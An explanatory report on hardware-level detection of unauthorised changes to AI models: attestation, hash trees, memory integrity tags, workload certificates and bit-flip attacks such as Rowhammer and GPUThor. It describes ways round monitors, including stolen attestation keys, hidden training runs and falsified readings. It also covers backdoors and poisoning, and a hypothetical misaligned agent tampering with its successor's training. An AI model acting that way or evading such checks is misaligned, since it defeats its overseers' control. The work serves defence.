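# Detecting unauthorised changes to AI models at the hardware level

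## What counts as a change to a model, and where could hardware see it?

Hardware-level change detection uses automatic monitors, in or next to the chips that run an AI model, to reveal when a person, a program or a fault has altered the model without permission. Its aim comes from computer security, which seeks to protect integrity, secrecy and availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that a model has integrity when it is free of secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. They think governments and companies have neglected integrity compared with model theft, even as software firms and public agencies come to depend on models' outputs.

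A chatbot may begin to answer differently because one bit in memory flipped, because its operator quietly swapped in a cheaper model, or because an employee edited the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. All three can be called alterations, but a device that detects one may miss the other two. This section therefore begins with what a model physically is and where its parts are located while it runs.

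### From a stored file to an answer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the stored numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs, and RAND, the American research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input, so they change with every prompt, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. Fine-tuning is further training that alters an existing model's weights. Developers often use it to give a model new skills or a different manner.

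Large models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic these models need, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). To run a model on a TPU, an ordinary server, called the host, reads the weights from a file on disk and streams them into the accelerator's own memory, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that the chip then loads the weights from HBM into its matrix unit, a grid of circuits that multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, adds that chunks of weights and activations pass through a small, fast memory on the chip before reaching the grid, where the weights stay in place while the activations stream past them, and that the results flow back to HBM, where the host can collect them.

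In a language model, the last of those results is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sampling software picks one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle reads the weights again, though some models use only part of them for each token. According to the guide, reading all the weights from HBM takes at least 10 milliseconds per cycle for a model with 200 billion 16-bit weights spread over 32 TPUs. Altering a weight in HBM can therefore affect the next token even though the file on disk is unchanged.

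### Five kinds of change

Accidental corruption can happen when a memory cell loses its charge and a stored 0 becomes a 1, or when a worn circuit multiplies two correct numbers and produces the wrong result.

An attacker can also flip bits deliberately, which makes the same physical change as an accidental flip. In the best-known technique, Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, sketches how an outsider might do this to a model. A crafted prompt would exploit a bug in a software library, the bug would trigger repeated reads next to the rows that hold the weights, and the flipped bits would make the model misclassify its inputs. The sketch combines known attacks and does not describe a real break-in.

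Substitution replaces the whole model. The motive may be only money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concerns providers who covertly serve a different model from the one they advertise and bill for. It counts quantisation, which stores the same model at fewer bits per weight, as one variant of this. A more malicious version is what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate weights with it.

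Unauthorised fine-tuning adjusts an existing model, typically by changing a great many weights by small amounts. Someone might do this to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Cruder edits are easier to find. Banerjee and Aarne point out that setting weights to zero leaves zeros that are easy to see, and that adding random noise makes the model's error rise sharply above the values developers log at each saved checkpoint. Careful fine-tuning may produce neither sign.

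The last kind of change alters the software around the weights but not the weights themselves. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering innocuous questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also admitted someone had got round its review process for prompt changes.

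Bugs in the surrounding software can also change a model's output without any tampering. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a period of poor answers from its Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another assigned high probability to tokens that should rarely have appeared, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates model code into chip instructions, and sometimes dropped the most probable token from the list of candidates. Whether this happened depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were enabled. A perfect monitor of the weights would have raised no alarm over these bugs or Grok's prompt.

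### Where a monitor could sit

The route from disk to answer offers six places to look.

A monitor can check a model's file by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that for practical purposes always changes if any bit of the data changes. This check is exact and takes little computation, but it covers only the copy on disk. Checking memory is better because it holds the weights the chip uses, but the monitor then needs trustworthy access to the chip while the chip is busy. Weights can also reach memory over the network instead of from disk. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes network cards that read and write GPU memory directly, without an intermediate copy in the host's memory, and developers use this route for ordinary updates. Host software that checks each file as it loads could miss weights that arrive this way.

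Hardware can check at the arithmetic units whether the chip multiplied correctly. This catches a faulty circuit but does not by itself catch a flipped or substituted weight, because the chip will multiply the wrong weight correctly. Catching a changed weight requires comparing the result with one computed from known-good weights.

Power readings and counters give less direct evidence of what happens to a model. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, propose meters that record clock cycles and similar signs of activity, and sign the readings with a private key on the chip. Large training runs are recognisable because they use many accelerators at a steady, near-peak load, with regular bursts of communication. But the paper acknowledges that an operator can add irrelevant computation or split the work between data centres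 to hide a run.

Network cards and switches carry the weights in transit and the traffic of training runs that span several machines. But each device receives information only about the devices directly connected to it. O'Gara and colleagues also favour encrypting the links between chips, which protects the weights from theft but would also prevent an outside network tap from reading the traffic.

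Checking a model's outputs requires no access to hardware, but the evidence they provide is weak. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a provider that answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper model leaves no trace in any single response. The paper's statistical test compares many responses with what the claimed model would plausibly write. When one request in ten went to a substitute, the test detected the substitution with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly accused honest providers at a rate of no more than 0.069 on each of 26 services. These results are respectable for a test that uses only text, but they are far from proof about any one answer. A dishonest provider can also evade the test by recognising the auditor's questions and sending them to the real model.

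The table shows what monitoring at each place could in principle reveal about each kind of change, assuming a trustworthy monitor and a good reference to compare against.

| Kind of change | File | Memory | Arithmetic units | Power and counters | Network | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption | If it hits the stored copy | If a stored bit flips | If a circuit errs | Unlikely | If it happens in transit | If the effect is large |
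| Deliberate bit flips | No | Yes | Only against a known-good result | Perhaps the repeated reads | No | If behaviour shifts |
| Substitution | If the swap goes through the file | Yes | Only against a known-good result | If size or design differs | If the weights cross it | Over many responses |
| Unauthorised fine-tuning | Once someone saves the result there | Yes | Training steps, if run on this chip | Training load, if run on this chip | If several machines train together | Only on revealing inputs |
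| Altered software | Only if the monitor hashes the software too | Not in the weights | Some compiler faults | Rarely | Prompt text, if readable | If behaviour shifts |

Memory is the best place to detect changes to weights, which explains why so much research concentrates on detectors inside the chip. The memory column is weak only in its last row. Power and network readings can expose fine-tuning only when the training happens on monitored machines. If someone fine-tunes a stolen copy elsewhere and loads the result, the change looks like a substitution.

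### One bit in a trillion weights

A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits (1 byte) each takes up about 1 terabyte. Some openly released models are larger. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes one with 2.8 trillion weights. One of Google's Ironwood TPUs holds 192 gigabytes, according to *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, so the one-trillion-weight model would need at least six chips for its weights alone.

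Now flip a single bit. A common hash function, SHA-256, reduces the whole terabyte to 256 bits, and after the flip roughly half of those 256 come out different. An average hardly registers the same event. Suppose the 8 bits encode whole numbers from −128 to 127. The worst single flip moves one weight by 128 steps, and the mean over all weights by

128 / 10¹² ≈ 0.00000000013 steps.

A million such flips, all in the same direction, would shift the mean by about 0.00013 of a step. An exact total would expose a single flip, but an attacker could cancel it with a second one. Summary statistics like these are therefore suitable for detecting gross damage, while a hash is better for detecting anything smaller.

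The hash has the opposite weakness, because it reacts just as strongly to harmless differences. Developers routinely overwrite weights on running machines, especially in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which one set of chips generates attempts at a task while another set uses them to compute new weights and sends those back. PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine*, the download page for an update tool from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, says the tool takes about 20 seconds to replace a trillion weights across thousands of GPUs. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports cutting the update time for a model of that size from 53 seconds to 7.2, and *fabric-lib* (2025) reports 1.3 seconds.

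The last of these systems also converts the weights during the transfer, from 16 bits on 256 training GPUs to 8 bits on 128 serving GPUs. The bits on the serving GPUs then don't match any file on the training side, and no single GPU contains the whole model. A monitor would need reference hashes for every piece in its final form, and new ones after each update.

### Sameness, permission and effect

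Discussions of tampering often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the bits have changed, who authorised the change, and what the change does.

A hash can answer only the first question. The second requires a record of permission, and ordinary software distribution already handles the two separately. For example, the PyPI page for Moonshot's tool lists a SHA-256 hash for each file and, separately, a signed statement that a particular workflow in the company's code repository published it. For a running model, the counterpart is attestation, a chip's signed statement of its identity and the software loaded on it.

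The third question is about behaviour, and it can't be answered from the first two. A reinforcement-learning update changes billions of bits with full permission. In Anthropic's case, engineers deployed the faulty changes themselves through the normal process, with bad effects. Grok's prompt change was unauthorised and its effect was obvious within hours, but there was no sign that any weights had changed.

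Poisoned training data is the hardest case. Banerjee and Aarne regard it as the main route for attackers, who plant malicious text where a developer will collect it, so that the developer's own training run builds the backdoor. The developer then approves weights that already contain the backdoor. Their hash matches and their signature is valid because the tampering happened before there was a clean copy to compare them with. How well anyone can detect danger by inspecting the weights is a separate question, and a much less settled one than whether the weights have changed.

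### Who might make the change

The attacks a monitor must withstand depend on the attacker. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues rank attackers by access: remote use of the software, privileged control of the software, the ability to run programs on the shared hardware or measure it, and physical possession.

A co-tenant is another customer whose program shares the chip or server. They cannot open the victim's files, but they may be able to read performance counters or flip bits in the victim's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows (Rowhammer). Bit flips are their most likely way to change a model, and the machine's owner has good reason to help detect the flips.

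Insiders start with far more access. An engineer who can use the training systems can fine-tune a model or replace a checkpoint with the standard tools for doing so. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need. If the person who tampers with a model also approves changes, the tampering will be recorded as an authorised update.

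The data-centre operator controls the host, the drivers and the building, and has a commercial motive to substitute one model for another. The operator can also falsify any reading that passes through its own software, which is the main argument for having the chip sign its measurements.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, with the money to buy undisclosed software flaws and recruit the target's employees. A state may also be the party under inspection, for instance under an international agreement to limit training. It would then own the chips and have plenty of time to take them apart. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want tamper protection that holds up against attackers potentially as strong as a state. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues also count the hardware manufacturer as a possible attacker, because it could build a hidden flaw into the monitor itself.

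The remaining adversary is an AI system with access to its own infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne describe a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, that tampers with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. They expect such an agent to have ample opportunity, since AI companies already use models to write code and plan to use them to automate research. It would act through software privileges it holds or can steal. It could not open a server itself, so a monitor that software cannot reach would be more useful against it than against a state, unless it could persuade or pay a person to do the physical work.

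## Can hardware prove that the loaded weights are the approved ones?

Any computer can hash a model's file, but whoever controls the computer can load different weights and still report the approved hash. Attestation aims to prevent this by taking and signing the measurement in parts of the machine that ordinary software can't change. This requires a chain of checks from the developer's approval to a remote party, such as a customer, an auditor or the developer's own security team.

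### The chain, link by link

The developer first computes a hash of the approved weights and signs it with a private key, which is kept secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who alters the weights can compute a new hash but cannot sign it without the private key.

The hash has to cover everything that shapes the model's answers. Developers often fine-tune a model by attaching a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, without changing the original weights, so a hash of the original weights alone would not reveal tampering with the adapter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a design for running a model on private inputs, therefore includes both the original weights and the adapter in one hash.

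Next, the machine has to start with verified firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware before an operating system loads. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains how secure boot does this. The manufacturer signs the firmware with its private key and stores the public key in the device's read-only memory. At start-up, the device checks the signature and refuses to run firmware that fails. Each piece of software then verifies the next before handing over control. Nothing verifies the first link in this chain, called the root of trust, so users have to trust it.

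Firmware with a valid signature can still be unsafe, because it may be an old version with a known flaw. In measured boot, the machine therefore records a hash of each component as it loads, so that an outsider can later find out exactly which versions ran.

The chip then signs these measurements with its own private key. Ruiloba Portilla points out that attestation therefore requires a secret on the device, unlike secure boot, which needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Anyone who extracts the private key can forge the chip's statements.

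Finally, the remote party checks the signed report. The report must include a random number that the remote party sent to the chip, which prevents the operator from submitting an old report. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the procedure for NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. The remote party checks a chain of five certificates linking the chip to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the others. It then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values. Programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

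All this usually happens in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. In AI data centres, this is commonly a confidential virtual machine, which runs a complete operating system and its programs in memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the host. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

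### Finding one altered block

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, can show which part of a one-terabyte model changed, whereas a single hash can show only that something changed. If the weights are split into eight blocks, the tree starts with eight hashes, one for each block. Hashing these in pairs gives four hashes, and repeating the process gives two, then one, called the root. Any change to a block alters every hash above it, so only the root needs a signature and a place in protected storage.

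The table compares the tree of an approved model with the tree of a copy in which someone has altered block 6. The hashes are invented and shortened to two characters.

| Hashes of | Approved weights | Loaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| All blocks (root) | 9c | **41** |
| Blocks 1–4, 5–8 | e0, 7b | e0, **d2** |
| Blocks 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 15, a8, 3f, c6 | 15, a8, **90**, c6 |
| Single blocks | 02, 6d, b1, 58, ee, 47, 1a, f9 | 02, 6d, b1, 58, ee, **83**, 1a, f9 |

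A checker starts at the root and follows the mismatch down to blocks 5–8, then to blocks 5–6, then to block 6. It compares two hashes at each level below the root. This saves almost nothing with eight blocks, but a terabyte split into one-megabyte blocks has a million blocks and about 20 levels below the root, so the checker needs only about 41 comparisons.

The machine has to hash every block once, when it loads the model. After that, it can recheck one block without rereading the others. To recheck block 6, it hashes that block again and combines the result with the stored hashes of block 5, blocks 7–8 and blocks 1–4, which should reproduce the signed root. For the terabyte model, a recheck requires hashing one megabyte and reading 20 stored hashes (640 bytes). The stored hashes can be kept in unprotected memory, since tampering with them would also produce the wrong root.

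An authorised change to one block is equally cheap to record. A reinforcement-learning update, which may alter every block, gains little from the tree.

### What NVIDIA's chips attest

NVIDIA publishes few specifications for its attestation system, so Gu and colleagues pieced together how it works from patents, scattered documents and experiments with the one open-source component. They found that the H100's signed report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* is more specific, listing the GPU's start-up firmware, its fuses (settings burned permanently into the chip) and the extra firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver itself, which runs on the CPU, so the measurement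 of the virtual machine has to cover it.

None of this includes the model's weights. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* offers reference files for drivers and start-up firmware, but NVIDIA could not realistically publish reference values for models that its customers keep secret. A valid report is good evidence that a GPU is genuine and properly configured, but it does not show which model the GPU is running.

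### Adding the weights

Software in the confidential virtual machine can supply the missing measurement. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) implements this on an Intel server with one H100. The processor measures the virtual machine as it launches, so a verifier can confirm that it contains the right measuring program. That program loads the model into protected memory, hashes it, runs the requested job on the GPU and hashes the output. It then places the hashes, the requester's challenge and the GPU's own attestation in a field of the processor's report, which Intel's hardware signs.

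For a single answer, the report covers hashes of the question, the response, the weights and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). A verifier can check the weights' hash against the approved value without receiving the weights.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, compared with running the same job on the same confidential machine without the measurements. This figure therefore excludes the overhead of confidential mode itself. Producing the signatures took about a second in their dataset experiments. In one of these experiments, hashing 5.47 gigabytes of data in memory took 3 seconds of a job that lasted more than five and a half hours.

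That is about 1.8 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the largest model they used, with 8 billion weights taking up 15 gigabytes, would take about 8 seconds to hash, and a one-terabyte model would take more than 9 minutes. This delay matters little for a model that runs unchanged for weeks. But some training systems replace a terabyte of weights in seconds, and an operator who wanted to attest every update would have to divide the hashing among dozens or even hundreds of processors.

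*Trusted Model Environment* hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result in every later attestation, which keeps the overhead down. It also binds each answer to the model's hidden instructions, so a verifier who knew the approved hash of those instructions could detect a change like the one to Grok's prompt.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or requiring trust in the chip, but it is far slower than a method with an 11% overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) puts the proving time of the most efficient existing system at roughly 71 to 93 times what a server with eight H100s needs to process the prompt. Such systems also prove computations by a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whose results can differ from those of the model the provider actually runs.

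Attestation is less mature for models that need many chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which eight of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) serve one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between those GPUs is unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic, again for up to eight GPUs. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks the virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure. For whole clusters of accelerators, Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* (2025) still lists efficient attestation, key management, secure connections and memory protection as areas that need work from security experts. *FlashProve-Next* notes that a protocol built on confidential GPUs does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

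### After the check

If a machine hashes its weights only at start-up and reuses that hash, it will keep signing the approved value even after something alters the weights. This is known in computer security as a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and the only remedies are to check the weights again or to prevent changes between the check and their use.

Rechecking can be slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues had to recheck training datasets, which are often too large for protected memory and stay on a disk where an attacker could alter them at any time. Their program hashes each record as it reads it. Training software reads records in random order, so the program multiplies the hashes together, which gives the same result in any order. It includes each record's position in its hash to detect swapped records. This let the program detect changes made on disk, but one analysis job took 577 minutes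 with the measurements and 332 without them.

The H100 instead tries to prevent changes. Gu and colleagues explain that it can set aside most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region that the host cannot read or write directly. Data enters the region only through an encrypted channel, with a tag that reveals any alteration in transit, but is no longer encrypted once inside. NVIDIA's design does not defend against attackers who open the chip's package and probe the connections to its memory, because NVIDIA considers such attacks highly impractical.

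This access control should stop a host administrator from overwriting the weights through the usual routes. It does not check the memory's contents, so it would not detect a bit that flips by accident or through Rowhammer. It also does not stop software inside the protected environment from replacing the weights, as update tools routinely do. The verifier has to trust the measured software to compute a new hash whenever it replaces them.

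### Checking memory on every read

Encrypted and integrity-checked memory narrows the gap further. When the accelerator writes a block of data to memory, it stores a message authentication code beside it. Unlike an ordinary hash, this short tag can't be computed without a secret key, which stays inside the chip. When the accelerator reads the block back, it recomputes the tag and raises an alarm if the result differs from the stored one.

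An attacker might still save an old block with its valid tag and put both back later, for example to restore a model's weights from before a safety update. Designers prevent this by including a version number in the tag, and they traditionally protect the version numbers with a hash tree whose root stays on the chip.

Reading an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory traffic, and any version numbers or tree add more. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an accelerator that avoids nearly all of this extra traffic. A neural network reads its data in a predictable order, layer by layer, so the chip can combine the tags of all the blocks in a layer into one and check only that. The layer tags are few enough to fit on the chip. The design can also keep a single tag for all the model's weights.

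SeDA combines tags with XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they differ. Since XOR ignores order, an attacker could shuffle the blocks within a layer without changing the combined tag. To prevent this, each block's tag also covers where the block belongs:

tag = H(key, data ‖ address ‖ version ‖ layer ‖ feature map ‖ block number)

Here H is a keyed hash, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and the feature map is the array of numbers the block comes from. Combining tags also delays detection. With a single tag for the whole model, the chip can't finish the check until the end of the computation, when it has already used any altered weights. To be safe, an operator would have to hold back each answer until then.

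Xuan and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, on 13 neural networks. The table gives their averages for a server chip modelled on Google's first TPU. SGX is Intel's older protection for CPUs, and MGX is an earlier accelerator design that does not store version numbers or a tree in memory.

| Protection | Extra memory traffic | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| SGX, 64-byte blocks | 30% | 22% |
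| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| SeDA | 0.12% | Under 1% |

With 512-byte blocks, MGX's slowdown falls to 4.3%, so part of SeDA's advantage comes from checking larger blocks. On a simulated phone chip, SeDA's extra traffic was 0.03%.

These numbers are excellent, but they come from a simulated server chip that reads only 20 gigabytes per second. A TPU that reads its share of a 200-billion-weight model in 10 milliseconds, as in the previous section's example, reads about 1,250 gigabytes per second, roughly sixty times as much. Nobody has yet shown that the encryption and hashing circuits could handle that rate without using too much chip area or power.

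The encryption also needs outside review. To save circuitry, SeDA derives several encryption pads from one by XORing it with fixed internal keys. In the basic version, the XOR differences between pads are therefore the same in every block. An attacker who learned these differences from known data could attack the encryption almost as if each block used a single shared pad, which is the weakness the design is supposed to avoid. This threatens the secrecy of the weights more than the detection of changes.

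Memory tags can't replace the start-up hash, because they show only that memory still contains what the accelerator last wrote there. An accelerator that loads the wrong model will give it valid tags.

### Certificates for everything a chip does

An operator can pass every check described so far and still cheat by running the approved model on attested machines and a different one on machines that nobody checks. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose addressing this with hardware-backed workload certificates. The chips would sign a record of every job, and the inspected party would have to account for all of them.

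The proposal requires secure boot that nobody can disable without leaving evidence, plus a private key that the owner cannot read or overwrite. Secure boot keeps the verification software in place, and the procedure then runs as follows:

1. The operator declares whether a job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, training data and users' data.
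2. The system software checks this declaration against the code and the movement of data. In training, for example, the weights take part in characteristic exchanges in which many chips pool their results.
3. The software checks whether the model, data and code have the required properties, such as a passing result on a safety test. Alternatively, it signs a log that the verifier can test later.
4. The verifier confirms that no certificates are missing.

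For the last step, the chips could keep a secure count of the certificates they have issued. Or each certificate could record how many GPU-hours its job used, and the total across certificates would have to match what the operator's chips could have delivered. A stricter option would make chips limit their own functions unless the verifier regularly confirmed receiving their certificates.

Baker and colleagues also consider ways to cheat. To guard against an operator mixing in chips that don't follow the protocol, compliant chips would require a certificate from their neighbours. If an operator temporarily swapped the firmware, a counter that can only go up would advance whenever the chip ran without properly signed firmware.

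Step 2 is the difficult part because an operator who wants to hide a model can encode its weights in data that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues list reliably detecting such disguises as an open research problem. A limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software, but the comprehensive version is only an outline.

They are also sceptical of the underlying hardware. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but others are permanent. NVIDIA shipped roughly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

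### Physical attacks on the signing keys

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used inexpensive equipment and physical access to a server to extract secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that the extracted keys included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. TEE.fail works on servers with DDR5 memory, whereas WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published a few weeks earlier, worked only on servers with the older DDR4.

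The attack also affects GPUs, though it does not extract keys from them. NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine as its anchor, and the researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, said their attack "also breaks GPU attestation". Someone with the stolen keys could run AI workloads without the protections that a verifier believes are in place.

Intel and AMD both published advisories. SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations.

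These systems often don't promise protection against physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues, for example, explicitly exclude devices placed on the memory bus and swapped GPUs. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but they also say that NVIDIA aims to stop devices on the connections to DDR memory from leaking data or code. TEE.fail extracted secrets with such a device at low cost.

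An operator with a stolen attestation key can sign a report that contains the approved hash while running any model. The verifier's check for revoked certificates won't help until someone learns of the theft. Confidential computing therefore can't, by itself, prove anything about the weights to a verifier who distrusts the machines' owner, such as a company cutting costs or a state under inspection. The verifier would also need cameras, seals or inspections to rule out physical tampering.

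The chain is much more useful against attackers without physical access to the server, such as a remote intruder, another customer on the same machine, an engineer who cannot enter the data hall or an AI agent confined to software. They would need to find a flaw in the protected environment. Such flaws are sometimes discovered, but finding one is far harder than replacing a file and editing a log.

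### What approval is worth

Even a flawless chain proves only that the approved bits were loaded. That is still valuable because customers today have no proof that the model they are using is the one that went through safety evaluations, as Ruiloba Portilla notes. The system by Chantasantitam and colleagues can provide this proof by signing a test score together with the hashes of the model and the test questions. A customer can then check that the model answering their queries has the same hash as the tested model.

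However, the score applies only to the questions in the test, which may never trigger a backdoor that was there before approval. In discussing international rules, Baker and colleagues similarly argue that confirming a model scores below some limit on a risk test doesn't establish that the test measures the risk.

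## Can a chip notice weights being altered while the model runs?

A hash taken at start-up cannot detect weights that change later, and SeDA, which checks memory on every read, has run only in simulation. Two other approaches also work while the model is running. One adds check bits to the stored numbers and tests whether the numbers still match them. The other measures the activations and looks for signs that the model has begun to compute differently. Researchers have tested both mainly against bit flips, the smallest possible change to a model.

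### How 13 flips ruined an image classifier

The damage from a flip depends on which bit it hits. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (the number's scale) and ten for the mantissa (its digits). Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight by at most about 0.1%, whereas flipping the highest exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 65,536, turning 0.01 into roughly 655. The layer then adds a huge product to its sums and passes the result to every later layer.

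Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers are less vulnerable to bit flips, because a single flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, and its accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

They then chose the bits deliberately. Their search uses the gradient, which training uses to adjust weights, to estimate how much each flip would increase the model's error. It tries the most promising flip in each layer, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats this on the altered model. Flipping 13 of the model's 93 million bits cut its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. The search needed a copy of the model and a small sample of images, but no correct labels.

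Flips in a language model can be harder to spot. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, reproduced an attack called SilentStriker on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. After 160 flips, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 70% to 37%, but its answers remained fluent, so someone reading a few of them might not suspect anything.

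All these experiments assume that the attacker can flip the bits the search selects, but in practice an attacker can flip only the bits that are weak in a particular memory chip.

### What error-correcting memory misses

The standard defence is an error-correcting code (ECC). The memory stores extra bits alongside the data and sets each one so that a particular group of bits contains an even number of 1s.

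A toy code for four data bits shows how this works. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers positions 4 to 7. An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. If one of the first seven bits flips, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position. The table shows what happens to the data 1011.

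| Flipped positions | Bits read | Failed checks | Total of 1s | Memory's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110011 0 | None | Even | Returns 1011 |
| 6 | 0110001 0 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Repairs position 6 and returns 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 0100001 0 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 0100000 0 | 2 | Odd | "Repairs" position 2 and returns 0000 |

The last row shows the dangerous case, in which three flips produce the same pattern as a single flip in position 2. The memory therefore changes a correct bit and returns 0000 as sound data. Real codes protect longer blocks, where some triple flips raise an error and others go undetected, as here.

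Like SeDA's tags, ECC's check bits are also valid for whatever weights a program writes, so a substituted or fine-tuned model passes every check.

### Flips on real GPUs

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card with ECC turned off. They produced only eight bit flips, but a single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. Another user sharing the card could carry out the attack. NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn on ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). Some had a reason to leave it off, since ECC can slow these cards down and takes up part of their memory.

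That advice held for about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four NVIDIA workstation GPU models and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with ECC off. There were enough flips that some landed in the same 16-byte block, the unit to which the researchers assume NVIDIA's error-correcting code applies. They found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips in such blocks.

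They then turned ECC on, which they could do only on the A6000. About once an hour, it detected a double flip it could not repair, and each time the GPU stopped all its jobs and needed a reset. An attacker could use this to keep a machine out of service. Triple flips were rarer, but ECC miscorrected them and the GPU kept running on corrupted data. Even double flips were exploitable, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one.

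Lin and colleagues used these errors to gain administrator control of the machine while ECC was on. This may be worse for a model's integrity than any flipped weight, because an intruder with that much control could load a different model.

The flips leave a record because NVIDIA's GPUs count the errors they repair. In these tests, the two triple flips occurred among roughly 190,000 flips in total. A sudden rise in repaired errors is therefore a warning sign that is easy to monitor, although an attacker who already knows where the memory is weak may cause far fewer errors.

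NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. In a summary by OSG (2026), a network of shared computers for research, NVIDIA advises owners to still enable error correction (ECC) but not treat it as a complete defence, and to isolate the host's memory from the GPU. It also advises them to monitor repaired and unrepaired errors, unexpected resets and the replacement of faulty memory rows. A driver update alone won't fix the problem.

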